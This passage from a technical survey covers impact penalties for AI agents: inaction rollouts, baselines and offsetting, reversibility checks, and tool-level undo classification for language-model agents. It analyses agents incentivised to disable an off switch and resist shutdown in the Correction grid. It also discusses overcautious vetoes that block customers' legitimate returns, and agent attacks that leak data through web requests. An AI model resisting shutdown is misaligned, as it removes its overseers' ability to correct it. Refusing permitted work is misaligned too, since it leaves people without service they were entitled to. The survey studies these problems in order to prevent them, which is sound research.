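A deviation measure based on reachability does better here. The robot can't catch a vase in free fall, so it loses access to every state with an intact vase as soon as it lets go, and the measure detects that loss. The measure doesn't help when the robot could still prevent the harm. If the robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt, it can take the vase off until the last moment, so states with an intact vase stay reachable until the vase breaks. By then, the breakage is part of the baseline.

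### An off switch with a two-step delay

Delay also weakens the penalty for resisting shutdown. The stepwise baseline gave a penalty of 250 for blocking an off switch, but only because shutdown was one step away. Turner and colleagues built a grid called Correction in which the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it doesn't, shutdown ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal.

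Take a single auxiliary reward of one point for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 250 at γ = 0.996. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second. Turner and colleagues put the value of this at γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The one-step penalty is the difference:

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

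If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, which is worth 0, it would be 250. The one-step comparison misses nearly all of this because a Q-value assumes that the agent then maximizes the auxiliary reward. After a no-op, the best it can do is disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty only measures the effect of disabling the switch now instead of one step later. Strictly, even that effect should be zero, because the agent is also running while it waits, so both values should be 250.

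With Turner and colleagues' default weight of λ = 0.67, a penalty of 1 on a scale of 249 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.003. Reaching the goal earns 1 − λ = 0.33, so disabling the switch is worthwhile. If the penalty were 250, disabling the switch would reduce the reward by about 0.67, which is more than the agent could earn afterwards.

The experiments fit this rough calculation. The basic version of AUP, which has no model, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that weight it had no reason to reach the goal either. A version that simulated the consequences up to step nine accepted shutdown at the default weight and also passed the other four grids. The length of the simulation made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events. Simulation did not help a variant that penalized only losses, because escaping shutdown counts as a gain.

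### How an inaction rollout works

The fix is to compare simulated futures of the actual and baseline states. From each state, the model applies one no-op after another and records the predicted states. The penalty depends on how the two sequences differ.

Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. This is simple, but misses anything that happens after that step. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps and give the near ones more weight. Let I(s) be the state that follows s after a no-op, Iᵏ(s) the state after k no-ops, and Vₓ(s) the value of s for some goal x. The rollout value of s is

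RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · Vₓ(Iᵏ(s)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of the values along the rollout. Splitting off the first term gives a recursion:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

The penalty uses the difference between the rollout values of the baseline state and the actual state, added up over all goals.

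Suppose the robot puts a vase on a belt and the vase will break two steps later. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 after it breaks, and let γ be 0.99. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. One step before the vase breaks, the rollout value is 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.01. Two steps before, it is 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.01 ≈ 0.02. In the baseline, the vase stays on its shelf and the rollout value is 1. The robot therefore receives a penalty of about 0.98 when it puts the vase on the belt, while the vase is still intact.

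A breakage n steps away adds γⁿ to the penalty. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.37 for a delay of 100 steps and less than 0.01 for a delay of 500. A single comparison at a fixed step instead gives full weight to a lasting effect that has appeared by then and none to one that appears later. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, lists the difficulty of choosing a long enough window among the main problems of this approach.

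An inaction rollout needs only the part of a world model that predicts what follows a no-op in each state. It also needs values for the predicted states, some of which the agent may never have visited. The recursion assumes that each state has exactly one successor under a no-op. If chance plays a part, the model has to average over many possible continuations. Even in the simplest case, the penalty now requires simulating a sequence of future states instead of modelling one step.

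### Harms the agent has already paid for

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that these rollouts do not fully solve the problem. It returns to the example of the agent that has to open the front door to go shopping, and adds a vase in the house that the wind will knock over if the door stays open.

Suppose the agent loses 10 points if a vase breaks. When it opens the door, the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards. In that simulation the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent loses 10 points. One step later, the open door and the coming breakage are part of the baseline, and the agent loses nothing more if it walks off to the shop. If it closes the door, it saves the vase but uses up a step and doesn't get its 10 points back. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it also loses another 10 points for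 changing the outcome. In both cases, the agent scores higher by leaving the door open.

A driving example has the same structure. A car accelerates on a straight road and then keeps moving at constant speed under a no-op. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, because the rollout includes the death. After that, running the light is the default and incurs no penalty, while braking may incur one. Similarly, an agent that builds a nuclear power plant and leaves the safety systems until last would have no incentive from this penalty to install them, because the radiation leak is already the default.

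The initial penalty can also be wrong. A careful driver who accelerates and means to brake at the light is penalized for a death that will never happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare for its landing because it can't do anything after take-off. Both errors come from assuming that the agent will never act again. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, which would require a model of all its actions, not only the no-op.

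### The trade-off with offsetting

An inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The table compares the options for a penalty that counts broken vases.

| Situation | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drops a vase from a tower | no penalty | penalty at the drop | penalty once the vase breaks |
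| The agent has opened the door and could close it | no reason to close it | no reason to close it | reason to close it |
| The agent has rescued a vase and could put it back on the belt | no reason to put it back | no reason to put it back | reason to put it back |

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo its successes, but also no reason to clean up after itself. Closing the door and putting back the vase both undo an earlier action, but they differ in how they relate to the purpose of the task. The designer wanted the vase intact, while the open door was only a means of getting to the shop.

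One compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase and collects its points, the new baseline begins with the vase beside the belt, so putting it back would count as damage. On the shopping trip, the reward comes only at the shop, so until then the baseline still begins in the house with the door shut, and the agent has a reason to close the door. This works when rewards are rare, but if the agent earns one at every step, the baseline restarts each time and becomes a stepwise baseline again. This method also still needs rollouts at each restart, or the agent could set off a delayed harm just before collecting its reward.

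Naiff and Goel consider a different compromise, in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. Within this window, the agent has reason to undo its own changes, including the door. Changes from before the window are part of the baseline. They think this may be roughly the right balance, because other people may have come to rely on an old change. If a robot put up a ramp a month ago and somebody now uses it every day, taking it down would do more harm than leaving it. The agent might still put the rescued vase back if the rescue and the return fell within one window, and it would miss any harm that came after the window.

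### Keeping future tasks possible

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues return to the inaction baseline and combine it with their reward for keeping future tasks achievable. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow.

In its basic form, each future task i consists of reaching one particular goal state and pays 1 on arrival. If Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to that goal under the best policy, the task is worth

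Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

and the extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, which the researchers set equal for all states, and β is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and acts as the probability that the current task stops in s and a new one begins. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula simply rewards reversibility.

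This basic form gives the agent a reason to interfere. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total of r_aux that a policy π collects from the starting state when the task itself pays nothing. An interference incentive exists if some policy π has

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In other words, an agent with no task could earn more by departing from the default.

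Such an incentive can arise in a world with only two states. In the first, a dish of sushi is on the belt, and in the second, a human has eaten it. Under the baseline policy, the world moves from the first state to the second and stays there, but the agent can also keep it in the first state forever. Suppose there is one future task for each state, both equally likely, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. The reward for the first step is the same either way. After that step, the baseline policy earns 0.99 · 0.5 ≈ 0.50, while keeping the dish away from the human earns 0.99 · (0.5 + 0.99 · 0.5) ≈ 0.99, because both tasks remain possible. The incentive disappears only if tasks that need the dish are at most a hundredth as likely as tasks that need it gone.

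To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. After T steps, the real agent is in state s and the simulated one is in s′. Both then set out for the goal of a future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both have arrived, so the value of the task is

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

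If the human has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the simulated agent can never reach a state with the dish on the belt. That task is then worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so it gets no reward for saving the dish.

In a deterministic environment, the interference incentive provably disappears. The slower of the two agents sets the value for each task, so that value can never exceed γ^Nᵢ(s′), the value the agent would get by following the baseline policy. Summing this bound over all tasks and steps shows that no policy collects more than the baseline policy. The proof does not cover environments with random events.

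The method penalizes delayed effects without forward inaction rollouts. If the agent makes a vase fall and break, the vase is still intact in the baseline, however long the fall takes, and the agent can no longer complete future tasks that need it. But the baseline relies on a simulated past that gets longer with every step, and the value of each future task is itself a forecast.

### The experiments on future tasks

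Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on five grids. Sushi and Box also appeared in the 2018 paper, while Vase now has a vase on the shortest path to the goal. The other two are larger puzzles, called Soko-coin, with two or three coins and the same number of boxes. In these, the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't recover them. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, because the coin disappears.

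The agents learned by Q-learning and estimated the extra reward from a sample of ten future tasks. An exact version calculated the distances between states, while an approximate version used a small neural network to estimate the value of any state for any goal. The results are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate agents. The table gives the number of times per episode that the agent interfered in Sushi or caused a side effect in the other grids.

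| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

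The reversibility reward prevents side effects only in Vase. In the grids with boxes, it fails for the same reason the unreachability measure did in 2018. The exact future-task method with a baseline succeeds in every environment where it could be run. When a network replaces the exact computation, the baseline still prevents most interference, but the agent misplaces about one box in three on the largest grid.

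The researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it with the network. A designer could do the same without a hidden safety score, so this test is fairer than the one in the 2018 paper. The researchers also did not use a perfect model of the no-op. The agent used its own experience of doing nothing, and where it had none, it assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but that assumption is easy to satisfy in these grids because only Sushi has anything that moves by itself.

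None of the five grids includes a delayed harm that the agent could still prevent, or a rescued vase that it could put back. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, but they support this with the door example rather than the experiments.

### Leaving the task's effects to the reward

Going back to the start of the episode also restores the agent's incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues address this with the task reward described earlier, which the agent keeps receiving for as long as the task remains done.

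Lindner and colleagues raise three objections, one of which is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step in impact penalties for rescuing the vase, and the designer gives it 5 points per step for keeping the vase off the belt. The agent could then do other damage penalized at almost 4 points per step, such as barricading the belt, and still earn a positive net reward if this helped to keep the vase safe.

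Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state. A robot that sorts parcels all day gets a small reward for each parcel, and no single condition marks the job as done.

The last objection is that an agent that earns a point for every step with an intact vase could lose up to 250 points, at γ = 0.996, if somebody switches it off. AUP with an inaction baseline accepted shutdown in the Correction grid, but the task there gave a reward of one point, only once. With a reward that continues indefinitely, the agent would have much more to gain by resisting shutdown, while the penalty would stay the same.

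Lindner and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause and effect. Given a causal graph of the environment, a designer could mark the effects of reaching the goal and prevent the agent from undoing them, while letting it undo anything else. The agent must then leave the rescued vase intact, since that is an effect of reaching the goal, but it may close the open door, which comes before the goal. The method requires a correct causal graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal state.

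### When doing nothing causes the harm

All of these baselines depend on what happens when the agent does nothing, which for a moving car is often a crash. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline fails to penalize spilled coffee and can also discourage safe driving. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it penalizes the agent for steering around a bend, because the outcome differs enormously from that of the no-op, letting go of the wheel, which carries no penalty.

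Running the baseline from the start of the episode helps if the car was parked then. Lindner and colleagues point out that it doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human at full speed, because doing nothing is already dangerous in the starting state. Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task in which a sudden interruption does damage, which would include surgery.

Lindner and colleagues hold that a baseline should represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues hold that it should represent what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, because its role is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. The latter view makes sense for a robot in a corner of the room, whose inaction leaves other people's affairs as they were. It is harder to defend for a driver, who causes the crash if the car crashes after they let go of the wheel.

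A safer default for the car would be to follow the road. But somebody has to write that policy for each kind of task, and avoiding that work was much of the appeal of a general impact penalty. Methods that let the designer name a trusted action also rely on the designer to supply a safe default. The guarantee that Overman and Bayati prove for their overseers holds only if harm stops once the system becomes cautious enough. At its most cautious, the system always takes the baseline action, so greater caution does not help if that action is harmful.

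### When every action looks large

In a chaotic environment, small differences grow quickly. If a difference of one part in a million doubles at each step, then after 20 steps it is as large as the state itself. The weather behaves somewhat like this, so a robot that crosses a room may change which storms occur next year. A longer rollout reveals more delayed harm, but also more of these accidental differences.

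Lindner and colleagues describe the result as an incentive to do nothing. With a high penalty weight, every action is penalized too heavily to be worth taking. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent moves, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. This matters most when ordinary actions such as walking have chaotic effects, and less when only rare actions such as firing a weapon do, since an agent can do most jobs without them. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with an excellent physics model can trace the consequences of each action further. Describing the world more coarsely, with regional temperatures in place of air molecules, removes some irrelevant detail, but changes to next year's storms would still be counted.

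In an AXRP interview (2021), Daniel Filan contrasted a butterfly whose wings alter the weather a year later with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the weather enormously, but only steering the hurricane seems to count as a side effect. Naiff and Goel would have the penalty count only the impact the agent can predict. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest that the penalty should compare probabilities rather than individual histories. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a hurricane on a given day next year. If the robot crosses the room, the chance is still 1%, so the measured impact is zero, even though the actual storms may be different. If the robot steers a storm towards the city and raises the chance to 90%, the impact is large. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on this idea.

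Averaging over chance events conflicts with the earlier case of a human who may or may not walk in. In that case, Krakovna and colleagues want a comparison with the one future that matches what the human actually does. For the weather, comparing with one specific history makes the effect of every action look large. A baseline that handled both cases would have to hold fixed the chance events that the agent doesn't influence and average over those that it disturbs unpredictably. Outside a simulator, the agent's world model would have to distinguish the two kinds of event.

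## Checking whether an action can be undone

A reversibility check uses a model to predict whether the agent could get from the state after an action back to the state before it. This is easier than forecasting everything the action might change, because the model doesn't have to predict events such as next year's storms. If the agent could get back, the action passes, on the grounds that someone can still correct a mistake.

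This looks like a question about the present, but the way back consists of actions that nobody has taken yet. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as

φ_K(s, a) = max P(the agent visits s again within K steps of taking a)

where the maximum is over all policies. This is close to the reachability used in impact penalties, with a cutoff of K steps in place of the discount factor. If putting a chair back takes 50 steps, moving it scores 0 for K = 10, so the answer depends on the designer's choice of K. It also depends on what counts as being back in s, since the clock on the wall moves on whatever the agent does. And a high score means only that the agent could go back, not that it will. A vase on a conveyor belt passes the check until the last moment.

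To check whether an action can be undone, an agent can use a world model to compute a path back to the present state, learn from experience which actions it can undo, or look up a label that someone has given the action. The first method requires the agent to simulate futures when it makes the decision, while the other two rely on forecasts made earlier.

### Computing a return path

A robot that explores has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which can't recover from a crash.

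They therefore pair the exploration policy with a return policy. The experiment may end at a random moment, and the return policy must then bring the robot home with probability at least δ, which the user sets. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that several simpler tests fail, including planning with an average of the possible worlds. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to always open or to be permanently jammed. In the average model, the door has a 50% chance of opening at each try, so the probability that it opens within ten tries is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, when the true probability is 50%.

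Even if a way home exists in every possible world, the robot may not be able to get home reliably. For example, one road might lead home and another over a cliff. If the robot can't tell them apart, no policy gets it home reliably. A list of forbidden states doesn't work either, because the risk depends on how often the robot visits a state. If a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing at each crossing, one round trip succeeds with probability 0.90 and ten succeed with probability 0.36. With δ = 0.8, one round trip is acceptable but ten are not.

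Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The stricter condition uses the average model but subtracts an amount for every move whose result is uncertain. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that keeps the probability of returning above δ. It repeats both steps after each new observation.

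The test used a map of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily get trapped in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, an ordinary explorer reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy before it got stuck in one. Caution improved exploration here, with a reduction of 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the uncorrected average model did as badly as the ordinary one. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all, and planning at 0.98 took 5.9 seconds per step instead of 1.6.

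The rover had exact information about which slopes it could climb, and only the heights were uncertain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation by starting from points known to be safe and expanding outwards. A robot without the rules of its environment needs another source of information about whether an action can be undone.

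### Learning from experience

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that tries to return to the starting situation. The reset policy earns its own reward for reaching states that resemble the start, such as a walking robot standing upright near the origin.

Before the robot executes an action of the forward policy, it looks up Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

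Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If an action's Q_reset value is below the threshold, the reset policy takes over at once. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q_reset is roughly the probability of a successful reset, so a threshold of 0.4 rules out actions with less than about a 40% chance of one. A person has to intervene only when several reset attempts in a row have failed.

In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated arm that pushed a puck earned the same reward as with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many as with ordinary training and earned a higher reward, since it spent less time lying at the bottom. The estimates came from an ensemble of 20 networks. A single network failed to learn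 the pushing task, probably because its errors in unfamiliar states directly affected the decision.

The method can't recognize a cliff until the robot has fallen off one, or off something similar. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that it treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The reset reward determines what the robot has to restore. For the pushing task, it mainly measured the puck's distance from its starting point, so a robot that put the puck back but broke a vase on the way would count as having reset the scene.

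Grinsztajn and colleagues train a classifier instead of a reset policy. The classifier is given two observations from the same recording, in random order, and predicts which came first. The recording provides the correct answer, so no human labels are needed. If an agent often moves a chair back and forth, either position may come first, and the classifier can only guess. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, so the classifier can learn that order.

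The agent estimates how likely the state after an action is to come before its current state. A value near 0.5 means the two occur in either order, and a value near 0 suggests the agent can't go back. If the value is below a threshold, one version of the method subtracts a penalty from the reward and another rejects the action. In small synthetic tasks, agents learned policies that never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the task reward. Grinsztajn and colleagues also applied the method to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them.

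Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging reversibility normally takes a working knowledge of physics, which the usual learning agent lacks. Temporal order is a simple substitute, but it reflects what the agent did in the recordings rather than what it could have done. If the agent opened many doors and never closed one, opening a door looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the classifier judges only a fixed window of time and applies one threshold to every kind of state. Its method instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state, and combines this with an explicit rollback step.

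Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify a more basic gap. An object that has rolled off the table and out of reach lies still, as does one resting safely on the table. In both cases, successive observations are identical, so the classifier has no temporal order to learn and can't tell the unreachable object from the safe one.

The benchmark varies how much of an environment is inescapable while keeping the task equally achievable. In one environment, a force pulls the agent into a sink more strongly than the agent can push back. With the largest sink, agents trained with *Leave no Trace* and similar methods ended nearly all test runs trapped. No runs ended that way in an environment with the same geometry but a pull of 0.8 times the agent's maximum force. For a simulated robot arm that learned without resets, the share of trapped runs also rose, from 10% to 95%, as the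 goals moved closer to the table's edge.

If an agent runs without resets and has a 0.1% chance per step of entering a trap, it has a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. It therefore has to reduce the per-step risk to zero. One method with a learned world model achieved this with its final policy, which crossed at high speed and was never caught, though its agent still fell into the sink while exploring.

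Shaik and Venkataraman test whether a state is recoverable by saving the complete simulator state, searching for a way back and then restoring the saved state. This is a far more direct test than any of the learned estimates, although the search can fail even when a way back exists. It also requires a simulator, so a robot operating outside one can't use it.

### Declaring what a tool does

Software agents act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a booking. Tools usually have documentation, so a person can write down beforehand how to undo each call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with five relations. Here w is the annotator's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1.

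| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | another tool exactly undoes the change | none among the airline tools | w |
| Bounded reversibility | the tool can undo its own change while some condition holds | changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | the agent can reverse the change at a known cost | changing a flight and paying the price difference | w · (1 − loss) |
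| Irreversible consumption | the call uses up something irreplaceable | spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | something leaves the system | emailing a certificate | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR first rebuilds a snapshot of the current state from the database and the calls already executed, without using a language model. It then works backwards from the last proposed call, looking for a relation that would undo each one given the snapshot. The whole undo path gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR vetoes the calls if it finds no complete path or the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 10% gives 0.81 and passes, while a loss of 20% gives 0.72 and fails.

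This constraint depends on more than the present state in the snapshot, because the relations are the annotator's predictions about what the tools will do later. POLAR never simulates the state after the call or tries out the undo. If the call removes something that the undo needs, POLAR can detect this only if the annotation is correct.

Kang and colleagues tested six mostly small language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The veto raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest scored lower. Results were worse on the shop tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process a return because returns count as external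 side effects, though customers presumably wanted many of them.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested the system with only exact inverses allowed. The airline has none, so the system blocked almost every call that changed anything. Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models and the only one in this test, still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of relations. A refusal scores well whenever the correct outcome is to leave the booking alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the backward search adds anything beyond general caution. It also didn't record whether the blocked calls would have done harm.

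*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) assigns each call to one of five classes without the search. R0 calls have no effect. After an R1 call, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 call, it can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost. Recovery from an R3 call needs a human or an outside process, and recovery from an R4 call is impossible. The class can depend on the call's arguments, and a call to an unknown tool counts as R4.

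An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of changes may meet only the first condition.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) rates tools on a coarser scale of four levels: compute, read, write and destroy. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

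### A refund, a deleted file and an email

Suppose a customer-service agent confuses two customers. It refunds $80 to the wrong one, deletes that customer's invoice, and emails them a confirmation that contains the other customer's address.

| Action | Undo | What must be true for the undo to succeed | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | charge the customer again | the card is valid, the money is there, and the agent has permission to charge it | two extra lines on a bank statement, and perhaps a fee |
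| Deletion | restore the invoice from a backup | the backup is complete, includes the last edit and still exists; the agent may write to the folder; no newer file has taken its place | nothing, if nobody missed the invoice |
| Email | withdraw the message | the message has not left the outbox | nothing if it was still there, otherwise the customer knows the address |

The refund is R2 if the agent already has permission to make the new charge and the fee is known. If the customer has to agree first, it is R3. Kovalenko and Redchych class refunds as destructive either way, because money has moved. Under POLAR, the new charge is a compensation, so the verdict depends on the size of the loss the annotator entered.

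The deletion is R1 only while every condition in its row holds. Without a backup, the same call is R4. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore requires confirmation that a copy exists before the call goes ahead, but it doesn't make the copy or test whether it is complete.

The email is R4 once it has gone out. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses send, and undoing the send during that time restores the previous state exactly. After that, deleting the message from the server removes it from the mailbox, but a customer who has read it will still remember it.

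An agent can check most of the conditions in the third column before it acts. But those conditions have to remain true until somebody notices the mistake, and observing the present state cannot guarantee that they will.

### What an undo can miss

Undoing an agent's mistake by restoring a saved copy can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit a text file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before both edits. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the program's edit and the second writer's. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits kept the second writer's paragraph. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a human to resolve.

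A similar test with a database shows why comparing with the starting state can mislead. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table, including the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a starting-state baseline would show no impact.

Restoring a backup cannot undo a data leak, and data can leak through calls that appear only to read. For example, an agent that fetches a web page may include private data in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's guard therefore treats a call that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read anything in the session, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of attacks on agents, Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, while a rule requiring confirmation before every write would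 have paused 18. The guard would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks.

Undo windows also expire. Suppose a company keeps deleted files for 30 days and the time until someone notices a mistaken deletion follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days. Then people notice e^(−30/20), or 22%, of the mistakes too late to undo them, even though each deletion passed the check when the agent made it. Waghmare and Sufi's format has a field for the length of the window, but their experiments didn't cover expiry. To use that field properly, a check would also need an estimate of how quickly people notice errors.

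Finally, the label can be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compiled draft classes for 536 tools, and one of them, with help from an AI system, rated a sample of 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The differences show how much a label depends on assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, though they don't measure accuracy because the rater wasn't independent. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has its own flags for read-only and destructive tools. When translated into the five classes, these flags differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools, partly because they can't represent compensation.

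Tests found errors that reading the documentation had missed. The draft listed a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, as exactly restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Closing a browser tab has no single correct class. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. POLAR can fail in a similar way if an annotator lists a way to undo a call but forgets that the call also sends an email. The search then finds the path back and approves the call.

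### Tasks that need an irreversible step

Sometimes an agent can choose a reversible way to do its job. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grids, two goals gave the same reward but the agent could leave only one of them, and the reset policy steered it toward that one. When a customer wants to buy a ticket or send a message, there is no reversible alternative. The check can then only flag the step, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

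Asking a person every time interrupts a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recordings under a policy of asking before every R2, R3 or R4 call, with the guard against leaks switched on. This would have produced 1,904 requests, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without one. A person who sees that many requests may start approving them without reading.

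Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, treat this as a problem of allocating scrutiny. For each call, the system estimates the probability of error p and the harm c that an error would do. It then picks the option m with the lowest total cost

γ_m · p · c + λ · k_m + μ · q_m

where γ_m is the share of errors that remains after the intervention, k_m is its computing cost, q_m is the burden on the user, and λ and μ are weights. Reversibility determines which options are available. The system can try a reversible change in a sandbox first, but an irreversible one can only go ahead directly, after an automatic check or after human approval.

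In this example, two calls each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A search with a harm of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 loss from running an automatic check, so the search goes ahead. A bank transfer with a harm of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.18. Approval removes 96% of errors in this model and reduces the total loss to about 0.06, so the system asks for approval.

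Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 task sequences of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. With the same amount of computation, ranking actions only by the probability of error left 14.75% of sequences with a serious harmful error, compared with 7.02% for their method. Allowing only automatic checks, whether or not an action could be undone, raised their method's figure to 15.53%. A simpler rule that gave the actions with the highest p · c the strongest intervention did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a human instead of 8.7%. A fixed risk budget for each sequence made the results worse because, once the budget ran out, the system spent its effort on harmless actions.

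These figures depend on assumed values of γ_m. In the simulation, 42% of errors remain after automatic checks, 15% after sandboxes and 4% after human approval, so a method without sandboxes and approval was bound to do worse. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every intervention, harmful sequences rose from 7% to 21%. The simulation supports matching the intervention to the type of action, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes a tired reviewer would catch.

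A designer can train the model to ask for confirmation itself instead of relying on an outside gate. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated office tasks in which it had to propose every deletion or email and get the user's confirmation before acting. Training reduced its unconfirmed destructive calls from 94 in 498 tasks to none and raised its success rate from 53% to 99%.

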